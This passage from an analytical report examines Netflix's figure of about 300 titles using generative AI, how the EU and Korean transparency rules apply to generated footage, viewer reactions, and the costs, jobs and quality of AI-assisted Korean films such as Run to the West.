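Earlier years may explain little of the mismatch. Lang points out that Netflix had publicly discussed only a handful of examples before July. If its productions rarely used generative AI before 2026, the total could have been, for example, 300 for 2026 alone and 320 over several years, and "about 300" would describe both. That is only a guess, because productions may have used AI for planning well before anyone announced it.

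The months between July and October are harder to explain. A steady pace of 300 titles in the 197 days to July 16 would give about 430 by October 10. This is a rough estimate and probably too high for a steady pace, because a count that starts in January would quickly include every production already under way, and many of those would still have been in progress in the autumn. But the letter described the use of generative AI by Netflix's partners as "scaling quickly", which suggests a faster pace. Either way, it would be surprising if the count had not risen in those three months.

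No newer official figure has surfaced. Netflix published its third-quarter results on October 20, ten days after the panel. *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results*, Stout's article for the production-technology site RedShark News, covered the letter and the earnings call and gave no new count. A higher number would probably have attracted attention, since Washenko reported the July figure within hours. But reporters had more pressing news in October. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) described a lower forecast for advertising sales, a new content chief and plans to lay off about 6% of the workforce.

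Netflix has not promised to update the count, either. Stout observes that the company has stopped reporting many figures, and that it is moving its report on what subscribers watch from twice a year to once a year.

### Three explanations for the mismatch

Lee may have repeated the July figure, which would explain why the number had not changed. He runs production in one region, so for a worldwide total he would probably use the number his company had already published. He also spoke shortly before the company's results, when listed companies usually avoid giving out new figures.

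It would not explain "the past few years", but loose paraphrase would. Those words are Perkins's, and his sentence is muddled. Read literally, it means that about 300 Netflix offerings have reached the service in that time, with no mention of AI. ANMTV gives no period, and the 15min headline has only "already". Lee may have given no dates, and Perkins may have added the period himself. The reporters in the July coverage had a written sentence in front of them and still changed what it counted, which shows how easily this happens.

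The remaining possibility is that Lee was counting titles that subscribers can already watch, accumulated over several years, while the letter included work still in progress. Perkins's statement that the titles had reached the service slightly supports this. Both totals could be about 300, because a series can spend many months in post-production and a count of released titles would lag behind. But this would require two different counts to give the same round number, and there is no other sign that Netflix counts the released titles separately.

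Most likely, then, Lee repeated the July figure and Perkins got the period wrong. If so, the number that made headlines in October was out of date and probably too low. Perkins's version also weakens his own case against Netflix, because it makes the spread of generative AI look slower than it was. Three hundred titles over several years would be gradual adoption for such a large producer, but 300 in about six months means the tools are already routine in much of its work.

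### What Netflix has not defined

Even with the right dates, the figure is hard to interpret because Netflix has not published how much AI use a title needs to be counted. One generated concept sketch might qualify a title, or Netflix might count only productions that used AI repeatedly or in finished shots. The word "workflows" suggests more than a single experiment, but the threshold may still be low, since the letter covers uses from early concepts to the delivery of the finished work.

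Even if the threshold for counting a title is low, 300 could be an undercount, because Netflix may not know about every use of AI. The letter attributes the use of AI to Netflix's "creative partners", meaning the outside companies and filmmakers who make most of the work. Netflix would have to learn from them what they used, and a designer who tries out a few generated images may not think to tell anyone.

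It is also unclear whether the figure covers only films and series that Netflix commissioned or also those it licensed after they were made. The mention of creative partners suggests commissioned work, and Netflix would have much less reason to know how the makers of a licensed film planned their shots. But "our titles" could include licensed work. Elsewhere in the letter, Netflix calls its weekly top ten a list of "our top titles", and that list in France has included *Secret Story*, a programme from the French broadcaster TF1. Netflix now also carries video podcasts and shows by online creators, and it is unclear whether a video podcast with a generated title sequence would count.

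A series normally counts as one title, but the letter gives viewing figures for individual seasons, such as the fifth season of the Mexican drama *Rosario Tijeras*. If the AI count also treats seasons separately, a series with two seasons in production at once would count twice, and there would be fewer than 300 separate films and series.

Netflix did not give a total to compare the 300 with. If it had 600 titles in production during those months, half of them used generative AI. If it had 3,000, one in ten did. The right total would be the number of titles in production in the same period, counted by the same rules. Dividing by the whole catalogue would make AI look rarer than it is in current production, because the catalogue contains thousands of older works that were no longer in production in 2026.

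A count of titles also weights every title equally, however many people watched it. By Netflix's figures, the action film *Apex* had 131 million views by July 12, more than twenty times the 6 million for the fifth season of *Rosario Tijeras*. Netflix hasn't said whether either used AI, but each would add one to the count if it had. Netflix already publishes viewing hours for each title, so with a list of the 300, anyone could calculate what share of the 97 billion hours that subscribers watched in the first half of 2026 went to AI-assisted titles.

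### An illustration with invented titles

The number of titles does not measure how much footage was generated. For example, a drama series with ten 45-minute episodes might use generative AI only once, to add a crowd to a stadium in a 60-second shot. The series would add one to Netflix's count, but only one of its 450 minutes, or about 0.2%, would contain generated footage. Even that minute would be only partly generated, because the actors in front of the crowd would be real.

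The 300 could also include a feature film whose director used AI only for pre-visualization and a short animation generated entirely by AI. Such a short is plausible, since Lang reports that Netflix has been hiring for INKubator, a unit that its job listings described as a "GenAI-native animation studio" for shorts and specials. Netflix did not name any animated work among the 300, and it told Cartoon Brew that films from its main animation studio would keep to traditional techniques.

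| Invented title | Adds to the count | Running time | Generated footage | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama series with one generated crowd shot | 1 | 450 minutes | 1 minute | 0.2% |
| Feature film with AI pre-visualization only | 1 | 100 minutes | None | 0% |
| Fully generated animated short | 1 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 100% |
| All three | 3 | 558 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.6% |

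All three titles are AI-assisted. Two contain generated footage, nearly all of it in the shortest of the three. Three hundred titles like the drama series would contain five hours of generated footage in 2,250 hours of programmes, while 300 like the feature film would contain none.

Some of the real titles certainly use more AI than the drama series. If each of the five episodes of *The American Experiment* ran for an hour, its 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage" would be a little under 6% of the series. Netflix chose to show this production to investors, so the typical title probably has much less such footage.

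Running time is an imperfect measure, though, because it doesn't account for where the footage falls. Sixty seconds of a full stadium might be the climax of the series. It also leaves out any influence that AI had before filming. If carpenters on a period drama build a palace from a generated concept image, the series has no generated footage, but every palace scene shows a design that came largely from the model. A share of 0% would hardly reassure a viewer who dislikes the use of AI in design.

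### How far "AI-generated content" fits

On a strict reading, AI-generated content in a film means generated footage that viewers can see. The three productions in the July letter qualify, since Netflix wrote that they used generative tools to create complex sequences. The published evidence shows only that somewhere between three and all of the roughly 300 titles contain such footage. The number is probably well above three, because visual effects are part of post-production and Netflix named the three titles only as examples. But some uses in post-production add no images, so the evidence doesn't show that most of the 300 qualify.

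A drama with one AI-generated stadium contains AI-generated content, but it would be misleading to call the whole drama AI-generated, just as one digital explosion doesn't make a western a computer-animated film. The A.V. Club's headline does not call whole titles AI-generated.

The broad reading counts any work that AI helped to shape. It has some merit, as the palace shows, and it comes closer to what Netflix's figure seems to measure. But "shaped" is too strong for some of the titles that a low threshold would include. A director may look at a generated planning clip, dislike it and shoot the scene another way, in which case the model has almost no effect on the finished film. "Generated" is also a poor word for this broader group, because most people will take it to mean that a machine made the pictures.

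"AI-assisted" is accurate for all 300 titles if it means only that somebody used generative AI at some stage. "AI-generated content" fairly describes particular sequences in an unknown number of them, but it is misleading as a label for all 300.

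## Whether viewers were told, and whether they mind

Perkins's accusation that viewers didn't know AI had been used is true of most of the roughly 300 titles. Since July, anyone who follows business news could have known that Netflix productions commonly use generative AI, but hardly anyone outside the company could have said which ones did.

### What Netflix tells viewers

Netflix has not published a list, but before the Busan panel it had publicly linked at least six titles to AI. It named *El Eternauta* in July 2025 and gave further examples in its next letter to shareholders. Android Headlines' *Netflix embraces generative AI to enhance recommendations and content creation* highlights one of these, *Happy Gilmore 2*. The other four are *The Investigation of Lucy Letby*, a true-crime documentary from February 2026, and the three productions in the July letter. Since the first two titles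 came out in 2025, the count for 2026 probably includes at most four of the six, or just over 1% of the total.

Most of these titles were named in letters and calls for investors, but the Letby documentary carried a notice on screen. LADbible quotes a disclaimer in the opening credits that some contributors "have been digitally disguised to maintain anonymity", with changed names, appearances and voices. PetaPixel's *These AI Avatars in a Netflix True Crime Doc Are Disturbing Viewers* (2026) describes a second label, "digitally anonymized", shown with two interviewees: "Sarah", the mother of one of the victims, and "Maisie", a friend of Letby. Neither notice, as quoted, mentions AI, and TV Guide's *Lucy Letby Netflix documentary slammed for ‘AI’ interview with victim's mum* reports that the closing credits don't either. The credits list eight "digital imaging technicians", but that job usually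 involves looking after camera footage on set. Viewers had to go to a promotional page on Netflix's website, *The Investigation of Lucy Letby Documentary*, for a plain statement that the filmmakers used AI.

Netflix was less open about an earlier documentary. Critics accused the makers of *What Jennifer Did* (2024) of using generative AI to manipulate photographs of Jennifer Pan, a convicted murderer. RedShark News' *Netflix Lays Down the GenAI Law* noted in 2025 that the company still hadn't commented. It also asked whether Netflix would mention AI in the credits or "just keep the use on record" in case somebody challenged it.

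No general policy on credits has become public since. Individual productions may still credit AI work, and some directors talk about it freely. Ava DuVernay did so weeks before her documentary *14th* reached Netflix, according to The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI*. But when Patrick Tomasso listed what he thought AI had done in *Cliff Booth*, he was judging by eye.

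### What partners have to tell Netflix

Netflix's AI policy for filmmakers is public, although Perkins calls the company "cagy" about its AI policies. Netflix published the policy, *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, in 2025 on the help site for the companies that make its films and series. The April 2026 wording matches the long extracts in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, though Netflix may have revised the text since then.

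Netflix expects its partners to report any use of generative AI that they intend. They then check the plan against five principles:

- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material that the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's data.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished work.
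- The AI doesn't replace performances, or work that a union agreement covers, without consent.

A partner who can answer yes to all five may only need to tell their contact at Netflix. Cineuropa gives moodboards, reference images and temporary mock-ups as examples of uses that need only this notice. Most of the planning uses on Lee's list would also qualify.

Netflix requires written approval for AI use when the output, such as generated footage, will be in the finished work, or when it involves a performer's likeness, personal data or somebody else's intellectual property. Netflix warns that even background material in the final cut can raise "legal, copyright, or trust issues with the audience". It treats some generated props as incidental, such as a historical document that the camera passes over. If a character reads the document aloud, a person must contribute meaningfully to the final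 version and Netflix's lawyers must review it. Main characters and settings that are central to the story also need approval, as would another killer doll for *Squid Game*.

The approval rule weakens one possible excuse for not publishing a list, which is that Netflix doesn't know which titles used AI. Netflix may well not know about every planning sketch, but if partners have followed the guidance, the company should have a written approval for each title made under it that contains generated footage. Viewers who object to AI would most like to know about these titles, and Netflix could probably publish their names without much new research.

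The rules are strictest for performers. A production needs a performer's consent to create a digital replica, which is a generated voice or likeness that people would recognise as that performer, in something the performer didn't do. It doesn't have to ask again for each use if the scene stays substantially as scripted, the action would be too dangerous for a human, or nobody could recognise the performer. Partners generally need consent for other alterations too, except customary ones such as cosmetic fixes and noise reduction. A model trained to alter an actor's performance may be used only on the production that trained it, unless everyone involved agrees otherwise.

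Netflix's rules on training data mostly protect material that it or its partners hold. Partners may not put unreleased scripts or images into a tool without approval, and they may not train a model on an artist's past work without legal clearance. The principles don't require partners to find out what a commercial model was trained on before they license it, so they would do little to reassure a viewer who objects to AI companies using other people's films.

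Partners owe all of these duties to Netflix. The company writes that audiences "should be able to trust what they see and hear on screen", and it tells partners not to fabricate news footage or pass off invented scenes as authentic. But it doesn't ask them to put a credit or label on the finished work, and the approvals involve only the partner and the company.

### The European rules and a generated crowd

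The EU gives viewers some right to know. The transparency rules in Article 50 of its AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. Massa, Grech and Scicluna, lawyers at WH Partners, explain that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed several other parts of the act but did not change this date. The rules were therefore in force when Lee spoke, but not when Netflix first published the figure of 300.

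Article 50 requires an organisation that uses AI professionally, which the act calls a deployer, to disclose any deep fake it makes. A deep fake is an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. For a series, the deployer would probably be the production company or the effects studio, but it could be Netflix itself when Eyeline does the work.

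In guidelines dated July 20, the European Commission (2026) explained how it interprets this definition. Suppose a drama shows two real actors boxing in front of three thousand generated spectators. The spectators resemble human beings, and they count as "existing" even though nobody modelled them on real people, because the Commission includes anything that could plausibly exist. Dragons and flying people don't qualify.

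So the answer depends on whether the crowd would falsely appear authentic, and the Commission considers what the audience expects. People who watch a drama know that it is staged. According to the guidelines, AI-generated background scenes and special effects in standard film production are unlikely to mislead them. One example that needs no label is a film with real actors, unaltered by AI, against a generated background. The examples mention prairies and ancient cities but not crowds. Still, a crowd filling the seats behind the boxers is also background, so it probably doesn't need a label.

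A close-up could change the result. The guidelines treat fully generated actors and simulated performances as likely to mislead. If the director cuts to a generated woman weeping in the crowd, and the scene depends on her reaction, she is no longer background. The Commission doesn't specify how long or how large a spectator must appear on screen to count as a performer. It also wants deployers to consider children and other viewers who are easily misled, which could matter for *Brazil '70* because it recreates a real match.

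When a film does contain a deep fake, the deployer has a lighter duty if the work is evidently artistic or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, but can do so in a form that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment, so a warning doesn't have to stay on screen throughout a scene. Viewers must see the notice by the time they first see the material, so a line in the closing credits would probably come too late. A short notice at the start, like the one in the Letby documentary, seems safer. If Tomasso is right about the altered performances in *Cliff Booth*, European viewers should probably get such a notice.

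Documentaries may have to do more. The guidelines list untruthful representations of people or events in documentaries among the likely deep fakes, and the full labelling duty applies to works that are both informative and creative. A generated battle in a series like *The American Experiment* is harder to judge than a generated crowd in *Glory*. Nobody could mistake the battle for film from the 1770s, which counts against a label, but viewers might reasonably take the uniforms and the course of the fighting as fact. The series predates the rule, so the question matters more for later series like it.

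Article 50 also requires companies that build generators to put a machine-readable mark in the output. An AI-generated crowd at an event that never happened would normally need this mark even when it needs no visible label. The software company CrawlQ (2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for generators on the market before August 2, so many tools didn't have to comply in October. Viewers wouldn't see the mark, and the Commission says deployers can't rely on it to inform viewers.

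### The Korean rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 31 requires a business that offers a product or service based on generative AI to tell users so in advance and to identify the output as AI-generated. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, these duties apply to businesses that deliver AI products or services to end users, not to the people who use them.

On that reading, the makers of the boxing drama are users, because they license a generator, or have an effects studio run one, and deliver a drama to the public. The duty to label would fall on the generator's supplier, whose customer is the studio. South Korea therefore probably doesn't require a visible label for the crowd either, though for a different reason than in Europe.

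If the act did apply to the filmmakers, the type of label required would depend on whether the crowd counted as a deepfake, which is unclear for a photorealistic crowd of invented people. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that the science ministry's guidelines require a clearly recognisable label for deepfakes. For other output, such as animated webtoons, an invisible watermark can be enough, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking*. The US International Trade Administration advises exporters that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, so a filmmaker who chose the wrong label in October would probably have faced neither at the time.

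Neither law would have given viewers the list that Perkins wanted. Both leave out planning work that the public never sees, and probably AI-generated crowds too.

### What viewers have objected to

Whether viewers mind is harder to establish than whether they were told. The Letby documentary drew the clearest reaction. TV Guide called the reaction "near-unanimous" and quoted Reddit users who found the altered interviewees distracting. One wrote that they couldn't focus on anything else when the AI appeared.

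The documentary's viewers had read the notice, or could have, and disliked the result anyway. They may even have known what to look for because of it. They were bothered by a synthetic face in close-up, speaking as a bereaved mother about a real crime, where viewers watch the face for signs of grief and honesty. A background crowd doesn't need to be nearly as convincing. The reaction is good evidence that some people dislike AI performers, or something close to them, but very weak evidence of how viewers feel about effects work.

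*El Eternauta* is a better test of how AI use affects viewership. RedShark News mentions a "fuss" over it, but Netflix renewed the series for a second season. This suggests that the fuss didn't drive away enough viewers to hurt the series, though it doesn't show that those who stayed approved of the AI or knew about it.

RedShark also describes public opinion of generative AI as "strongly negative", and cites the angry reaction to its own article on *The Brutalist*. Its readers work in or follow film technology, and the angriest were the most likely to respond. Reddit threads have the same weakness, so they show what some people object to but not how many people object. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample separate questions about the use of AI for backgrounds, scripts and performers, because someone who answers "no" to AI in films may be thinking of any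 of the three. An experiment could also show two groups the same stadium scene, with an AI label for only one group, and compare how much they enjoyed it.

Sarandos described a fall in engagement at a Chinese maker of micro-dramas. If his figure is accurate, the fall suggests that viewers react strongly when AI replaces everything, including the performers. It doesn't show how they react to a drama that uses AI for one crowd.

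### Whether the objection comes mainly from Hollywood

According to The A.V. Club, Lee and Kang both suggested that the fuss over AI comes mainly from Hollywood. The Chinese case is also relevant to that suggestion. Perkins doesn't report either man citing a survey or other evidence for it.

The claim of a simple divide between Eastern and Western audiences looks weak. The complaints about the Letby documentary concerned a British case, and British outlets reported many of them. Stuff, a South African site, responded to the July letter with open sarcasm. Korean audiences stayed away from *Run to the West*, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI, and the director Kim Sung-soo once feared the technology himself. The Korean parliament passed a law meant to let people know when they are dealing with generated material. None of this proves that Koreans mind as much as Americans do, which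 would take the same survey questions in both countries.

Hollywood is also less united than the suggestion implies. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, describes private meetings that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, have organised since November 2023. Filmmakers, actors and studio executives met people from Silicon Valley, and a larger gathering of 120 produced the group's first public statement in August 2026. The statement proposes that Hollywood stop treating all AI as the same thing, and sets apart "Human Generative Workflows", in which people keep detailed creative control. Lee and Thurston argued something quite similar in Busan. Affleck, Fincher and DuVernay have also adopted AI tools.

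The suggestion is more plausible if it refers to organised opposition within the industry. American actors and writers have unions that can strike, and the first of Kennedy's meetings followed the long strikes of 2023. Netflix tells partners to meet guild requirements "where applicable", so a performer's protection depends partly on where the production is based. Film workers in a country with weaker unions may have the same worries but fewer ways to make a studio address them. If Santos reported it correctly, Kang's warning about the role of professionals is a Korean version of the objection that he and Lee reportedly attributed to Hollywood.

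## Savings, jobs and quality

Kang Yun-sung told the Busan audience that AI would cut the cost of *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%, the figure from the panel most directly relevant to what film workers earn. It is an estimate for an unfinished film. Kang's team calculated it "for financing", as The A.V. Club quotes him, so it was part of their case to investors. The team had a reason to be optimistic, because investors risk less on a cheaper film, but also a reason to be careful, because producers who run over budget usually have to ask the same investors for more money.

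### What the estimate includes

Kang did not say how much of the 40% comes from replacing conventional effects and how much from the simpler, shorter shoot. No budget for the film is public, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into an amount of money.

*Apartment*, a horror film from the Korean entertainment company CJ ENM, had an extremely simple shoot. The actors worked in front of a green screen for four days, with no sets, according to *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026), an article on the website of Google, which supplied the AI tools. A feature normally takes weeks to film, and every day cut saves the pay of everyone on set and the hire of cameras, lights and vehicles. CJ ENM says the film cost a fifth as much as a conventional production, according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Production costs are one-fifth* (2026). *The Gulf of Aden* could also save on ships, fuel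 and days lost to bad weather.

Kang's test video, which his team made entirely with AI, is limited evidence about cost. A test video is a short sample that shows investors roughly how the film will look. It can persuade them that the ships look real, but making a few minutes of footage doesn't require keeping faces, uniforms and ships consistent over a whole feature. According to Baek (2026), in *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen*, the makers of *Raphael*, a fully AI-generated film of 138 minutes, spent 14 months on editing to keep their characters' appearance and movements consistent.

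Kang was less exact about a film he had already finished. When he presented *Run to the West* to the press in October 2025, he said he didn't know how much AI had saved. But he said an explosion that takes four to five days with conventional effects had taken a couple of hours, according to Financial News' *'Hanseul Kwon' Director Kang Yun-seong* (2025). Resonate's *Korean Filmmakers Including 'Train To Busan' Director Turn to AI* (2025) gives a time of ten minutes for a car explosion. These may be different explosions, but an investor couldn't work out the cost of a whole film from either figure.

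Other estimates vary widely. According to *Korea Rents The Pipeline* (Park, 2026), a patent granted to the company that became Netflix's InterPositive "conservatively" puts the savings on filming at 10 to 20% of total production costs, but gives no method. *Lessons from the Box Office Failure of ‘Run to the West’* (Jung, 2025) cites estimates of 30 to 50% for films that keep human actors and use AI for the effects, but doesn't name a source. Kang's 40% is plausible for an effects-heavy film, but like Netflix's own claims, it depends on what the conventional version would have cost.

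### An illustration with a budget of 10 billion won

Suppose a film would cost 10 billion won (about $7.5 million) to make conventionally, which is a fairly modest budget. The Asia Business Daily's *How Did 'Pamyo' Make Money at the Theater?* put small and mid-sized Korean films with a few famous actors at nearly 8 to 9 billion won in 2024, and major studio films at 20 to 30 billion. A 40% saving would reduce the 10 billion won budget to 6 billion. The amounts in this table are invented.

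| Part of the saving | Total (billion won) | Wages | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional effects no longer needed | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Shooting days cut | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| New spending on AI | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Net saving | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The wages in the first row would have gone to artists who build, animate and light digital images. Those in the second would have gone to camera crews, electricians, drivers, make-up artists and extras. The other costs include computers, office rent, the effects studio's profit, equipment and hired boats. The negative amounts are what the production now pays for AI artists and software.

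Some workers almost certainly lost wages, however the production saved money. A freelancer who would have worked fifty days earns less if the shoot lasts thirty. But nobody outside the production of *The Gulf of Aden* knows how the 40% divides between effects and filming, how much of an effects studio's bill goes to salaries, or whether Kang's team had already deducted the cost of AI. If most of the saving came from not having to hire ships, wages might make up only 1.6 billion of the 4 billion won. An artist on a permanent salary may also move to another project.

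### Lost work or additional films

The InterPositive patent is unusually explicit about whose work the savings replace. Park's summary lists background actors, stand-ins, second units (the smaller crews that film action and scenery without the main cast), reshoots and distant locations. Most of these are people or require people, so an AI tool that removes the need for them takes away paid work on any film that would have been made anyway.

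Kwon Han-seul, Kang's co-director on *Run to the West*, disputes that this leads to unemployment. He told The Korea Times (2025) that if ten people can make what used to take twenty, the result will be two works rather than ten people losing their jobs. That outcome depends on someone paying for the second work.

Suppose wages made up 6 billion of the original 10 billion won in the illustration, and 3.5 billion of the cheaper version's 6 billion. If investors put the 4 billion they saved into more films of the same kind, film workers would earn about 5.8 billion in total, nearly as much as before. If investors put it into something other than films, film workers would earn 2.5 billion less than before. Even if the savings went into more films, some of the wages would go to different people, and the next production may not hire an experienced lighting artist to run an AI model.

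The argument that AI makes additional films possible is strongest where nobody would have paid for a conventional version. The director Park Sin-woo made a short, *Girl with a Blade: Happy Day*, with AI in about four months. *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports his estimate that a live-action version could have cost 5 to 10 billion won. Hardly any investor would spend even 5 billion won on a short, so AI probably took very little effects work away from anyone.

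Korean science fiction, which Kang mentioned in Busan, is a harder case because investors have lost money on it. The second *Alienoid* film cost 37 billion won and drew 1.43 million viewers but needed 8 million to break even, according to The Korea Times (2024). If AI had cut the cost by 40% and the break-even point had fallen in proportion, the film would still have needed 4.8 million viewers, more than three times its actual audience. The film would still have lost money, but the smaller loss might have made it easier to fund the next attempt.

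### Evidence on jobs

No known employment figures for visual effects in 2025 or 2026, in Korea or elsewhere, isolate the effect of AI. A fall in the number of artists would be hard to attribute to AI, because studios also cut staff when film companies order fewer productions or move work to countries with better tax incentives.

Effects studio executives have mostly offered assurances about jobs. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) covers a discussion among seven executives from companies including Industrial Light & Magic and Sony Pictures Imageworks, held in Turin four days after the Busan panel. Shawn Walsh of the effects company Cinesite said that studios would need artists "for the foreseeable future to manage this transition". That assurance covers work during the transition, but not how many artists a studio will need afterwards.

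There is some evidence of hiring. In the Cine21 article *AI는 영화를 어떻게 바꾸었나*, 조 (2026) reports that the Korean effects company Westworld set up an AI unit and recently recruited specialists in two traditional skills, painted backgrounds and compositing, to work in it. The unit made shots of a lion for a television drama after no Korean company could supply a digital lion in time. That work might otherwise have gone abroad or not been done. 조 gives no company-wide staff numbers, so the hiring may have come alongside cuts in other parts of the company.

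Adoption is easier to measure than jobs. Park cites a Korea Creative Content Agency survey in which the share of content companies using generative AI rose from 7.8% at the end of 2023 to 32.1% at the end of 2025. The survey covers all kinds of content companies, not only film companies, and a company that adopts AI may shrink, grow or stay the same size. Only 2.9% owned a generative system. Most other users presumably pay a supplier, often a foreign one, so some money that once went to Korean artists may now go abroad as software fees.

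AI also creates work, much of it in choosing among results. For *Agent Kim Reactivated*, a 2026 Korean television drama, Morpheus Studio generated more than 2,000 shots, and people had to look at all of them to choose the 289 kept for a sequence of about three minutes. Nothing in the sequence was filmed, whereas a conventional version would have needed a crew, a location and probably several days with the lead actor. For *The New Threshold of Creative Labor*, Sönmez and Gülay interviewed eight Turkish film professionals about such changes, and they call the pattern "Assisted Creativity under Resource Scarcity". Eight interviews can help describe how jobs change but can't be used to estimate how many jobs remain.

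### Korea's financing slump

In 2025, Kang presented AI as an answer to a shortage of money. He said conventional films could cost more than 10 billion won, and that filmmakers had to limit their imagination and stick to fewer genres because investors were hard to find.

The South Korean film market was poor at the time. Box-office revenue fell by 33% in the first half of 2025, to 408 billion won, according to Korean Film Council data reported in *South Korean box office suffers historic first-half decline* (Moon, 2025). *The '10 Million Viewer Fantasy' Is Over* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that Korean cinemas sold 106.08 million tickets that year and describes a freeze on investment.

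Ticket sales have since recovered. The Korean Film Council's *South Korea's 2026 Box Office Rebound* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at 579 billion won, up 41.9% on a year earlier and close to the pre-pandemic average. But one film, *The King's Warden*, sold 16.91 million tickets, nearly 30% of the total for those six months. Investors could reasonably remain nervous about a market that depends so much on one hit. In late August, The Korea Times' *Why are Korean films struggling to compete in summer blockbuster race?* (2026) said weak investment was still making big-budget Korean films harder to produce.

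These figures are ticket counts, and no total has been found for the money invested in Korean films or for the projects that producers abandoned. The closest measure of unmet demand is the number of applications to a new Film Council fund for AI-based films. 조 reports that 134 projects applied for about eight places in the fund's feature category, or roughly 17 per place. Many filmmakers clearly want to use AI, or at least want the funding. Some of the 134 films may not depend on AI, since a director whose script could be filmed with or without it has every reason to apply.

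### *Run to the West* as a test of quality

*Run to the West* is the best available test of Kang's approach, because audiences have seen the finished film. The project began when KT, a Korean telecommunications company, suggested that he make a short with AI. Kang revised a script he had written 25 years earlier, about people caught between this world and the afterlife. He planned a two-hour film and then split it in two, so the 61-minute film that opened in October 2025 tells half the story. It cost about 1.5 billion won, according to Resonate.

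The crew filmed real actors at real locations in Seoul, including the Gwanghwamun district and the Jogyesa temple. Kwon led the AI work, which produced the initial creature designs and the action sequences. An effects team fixed the tools' errors. Kang said the Gwanghwamun explosion used no conventional computer graphics. At the temple, where the light was more delicate, the team had to combine AI with conventional effects.

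Kang said the biggest constraint was that actors and creatures could not touch each other. In some scenes the team used a performer in a green suit, whom artists could later replace with a creature, or filmed elements separately and combined them. The tools improved during production, and the team switched to newer versions as they arrived.

*Run to the West* had 27,996 admissions, according to Resonate, which says it needed 200,000 to break even. That is far short, but Resonate gives no source for either number, and no page from the Film Council's ticketing database has been found to confirm them. The break-even figure also looks low. *Pamyo*, a conventional Korean horror film, cost 14 billion won and needed 3.3 million viewers to break even. At the same ratio of viewers to cost, *Run to the West* would have needed about 350,000, so its makers may have been counting on other income.

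The response to the images was poor too. Jung writes that audiences compared the creatures, which include guardians based on the twelve animals of the zodiac, to clips from YouTube Shorts. TenAsia's *Director Kang Yoon-sung Unveils Korea's First AI-Driven Feature Film 'Jungang-gye'* was more positive, calling the attempt "not yet perfect" but seeing potential to save time and money. Jung blames the rush to use AI commercially rather than the technology itself, but the two are hard to separate, because the filmmakers could not have made better creatures in 2025 just by using the same tools more wisely.

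Inexpensive spectacle was not enough to bring people to the cinema for *Run to the West*. The film's failure doesn't show how much the AI contributed, since viewers may also have been put off by the unusual length, the unfinished story or the script. The weak market may have contributed too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Yeon Sang-ho's *The Ugly* was released in Korean cinemas that same autumn and drew more than a million viewers on a budget of about 200 million won. Expensive conventional effects don't guarantee an audience either. The second *Alienoid* film reached 18% of the audience it needed, compared with 14% for *Run to the West*.

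It is also a test of tools that filmmakers have since replaced. In Edaily's *강윤성 감독 "AI 기술? 천지차이로 달라져…올해 기점 될 것* (2026), an interview published a week after the panel, Kang said that AI had changed beyond comparison between *Run to the West* and *The Gulf of Aden*. He has a film to promote, but other productions support his claim. *Steelay*, a 90-minute science fiction film with no live actors on screen, cost around 1 billion won or less and opened in October 2026. Baek (2026), in *'Steelay' opens new era for AI feature films*, noticed AI elements but judged it a complete commercial film, and credited human selection and finishing work. One favourable review and one failure are too little evidence to show whether audiences will pay to see such films.

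### The limits the panellists named

Kimball Thurston's difficulty with accurate colour in Busan matches what Kang had found a year earlier. Kang said that the generated images in *Run to the West* had enough resolution for the cinema, but that his team could adjust their colours only within a narrow range. He also said that their textures never quite blended with the filmed footage. After filming, a colourist brightens, darkens and tints each shot so that a scene looks continuous. Cinema cameras record more detail in light and shadow than viewers normally see, which gives the colourist room to make these changes. A generated image with less of that detail can visibly degrade when the colourist adjusts it to match the shots around it.

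One way around the problem is to keep generated and filmed images apart. Morpheus built its sequence for *Agent Kim Reactivated* to stand on its own, with no cuts between the two. This works for a self-contained flashback, but it wouldn't work for a crowd behind a real boxer, or for a naval film that cuts between actors on a deck and generated ships around them.

Kang also doubted that AI images can convey emotion well yet. Filmmakers often deal with this by giving the model a human performance to follow. Hwang Se-jun, who directed the AI work on the short *The Old Man and the Piano*, found that a model got the rhythm of the piano playing nearly right but not the piece. He had two pianists practise the music for a week, filmed them from several angles and used the footage as a reference. Chen calls the result one of the film's most convincing moments. The film still needed the pianists' work,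 although the audience saw a generated character at the piano.

A Korean film due in January 2027, whose title transliterates as *Genfluencer*, will be a more demanding test of AI. Its makers used AI to create a main character, and a project manager at the studio told 조 that the film centres on one woman's emotions and story. Earlier AI films relied more on creatures and spectacle, where a stiff face matters less.

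Kang's warning that automating creative steps could weaken collaboration is as much about quality as about jobs. A set designer may tell a director that a room makes no sense for the character who lives in it, and a camera operator may find a better angle during rehearsal. A model produces another version of what the director requested, so a director working alone with one has fewer chances to hear that the idea is wrong.

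Bang Hyo-rin, an actor in Kang's *Run to the West*, described a more encouraging experience. Working with AI, Bang said, made communication with the crew more important, because everyone had to share an understanding of the script and storyboard. Actors reacting to a creature that isn't there need somebody to tell them where it is and what it is doing. But that film still had actors, locations and an effects team. *Apartment* had no sets to build, and 조 notes that one person can now make a film alone.
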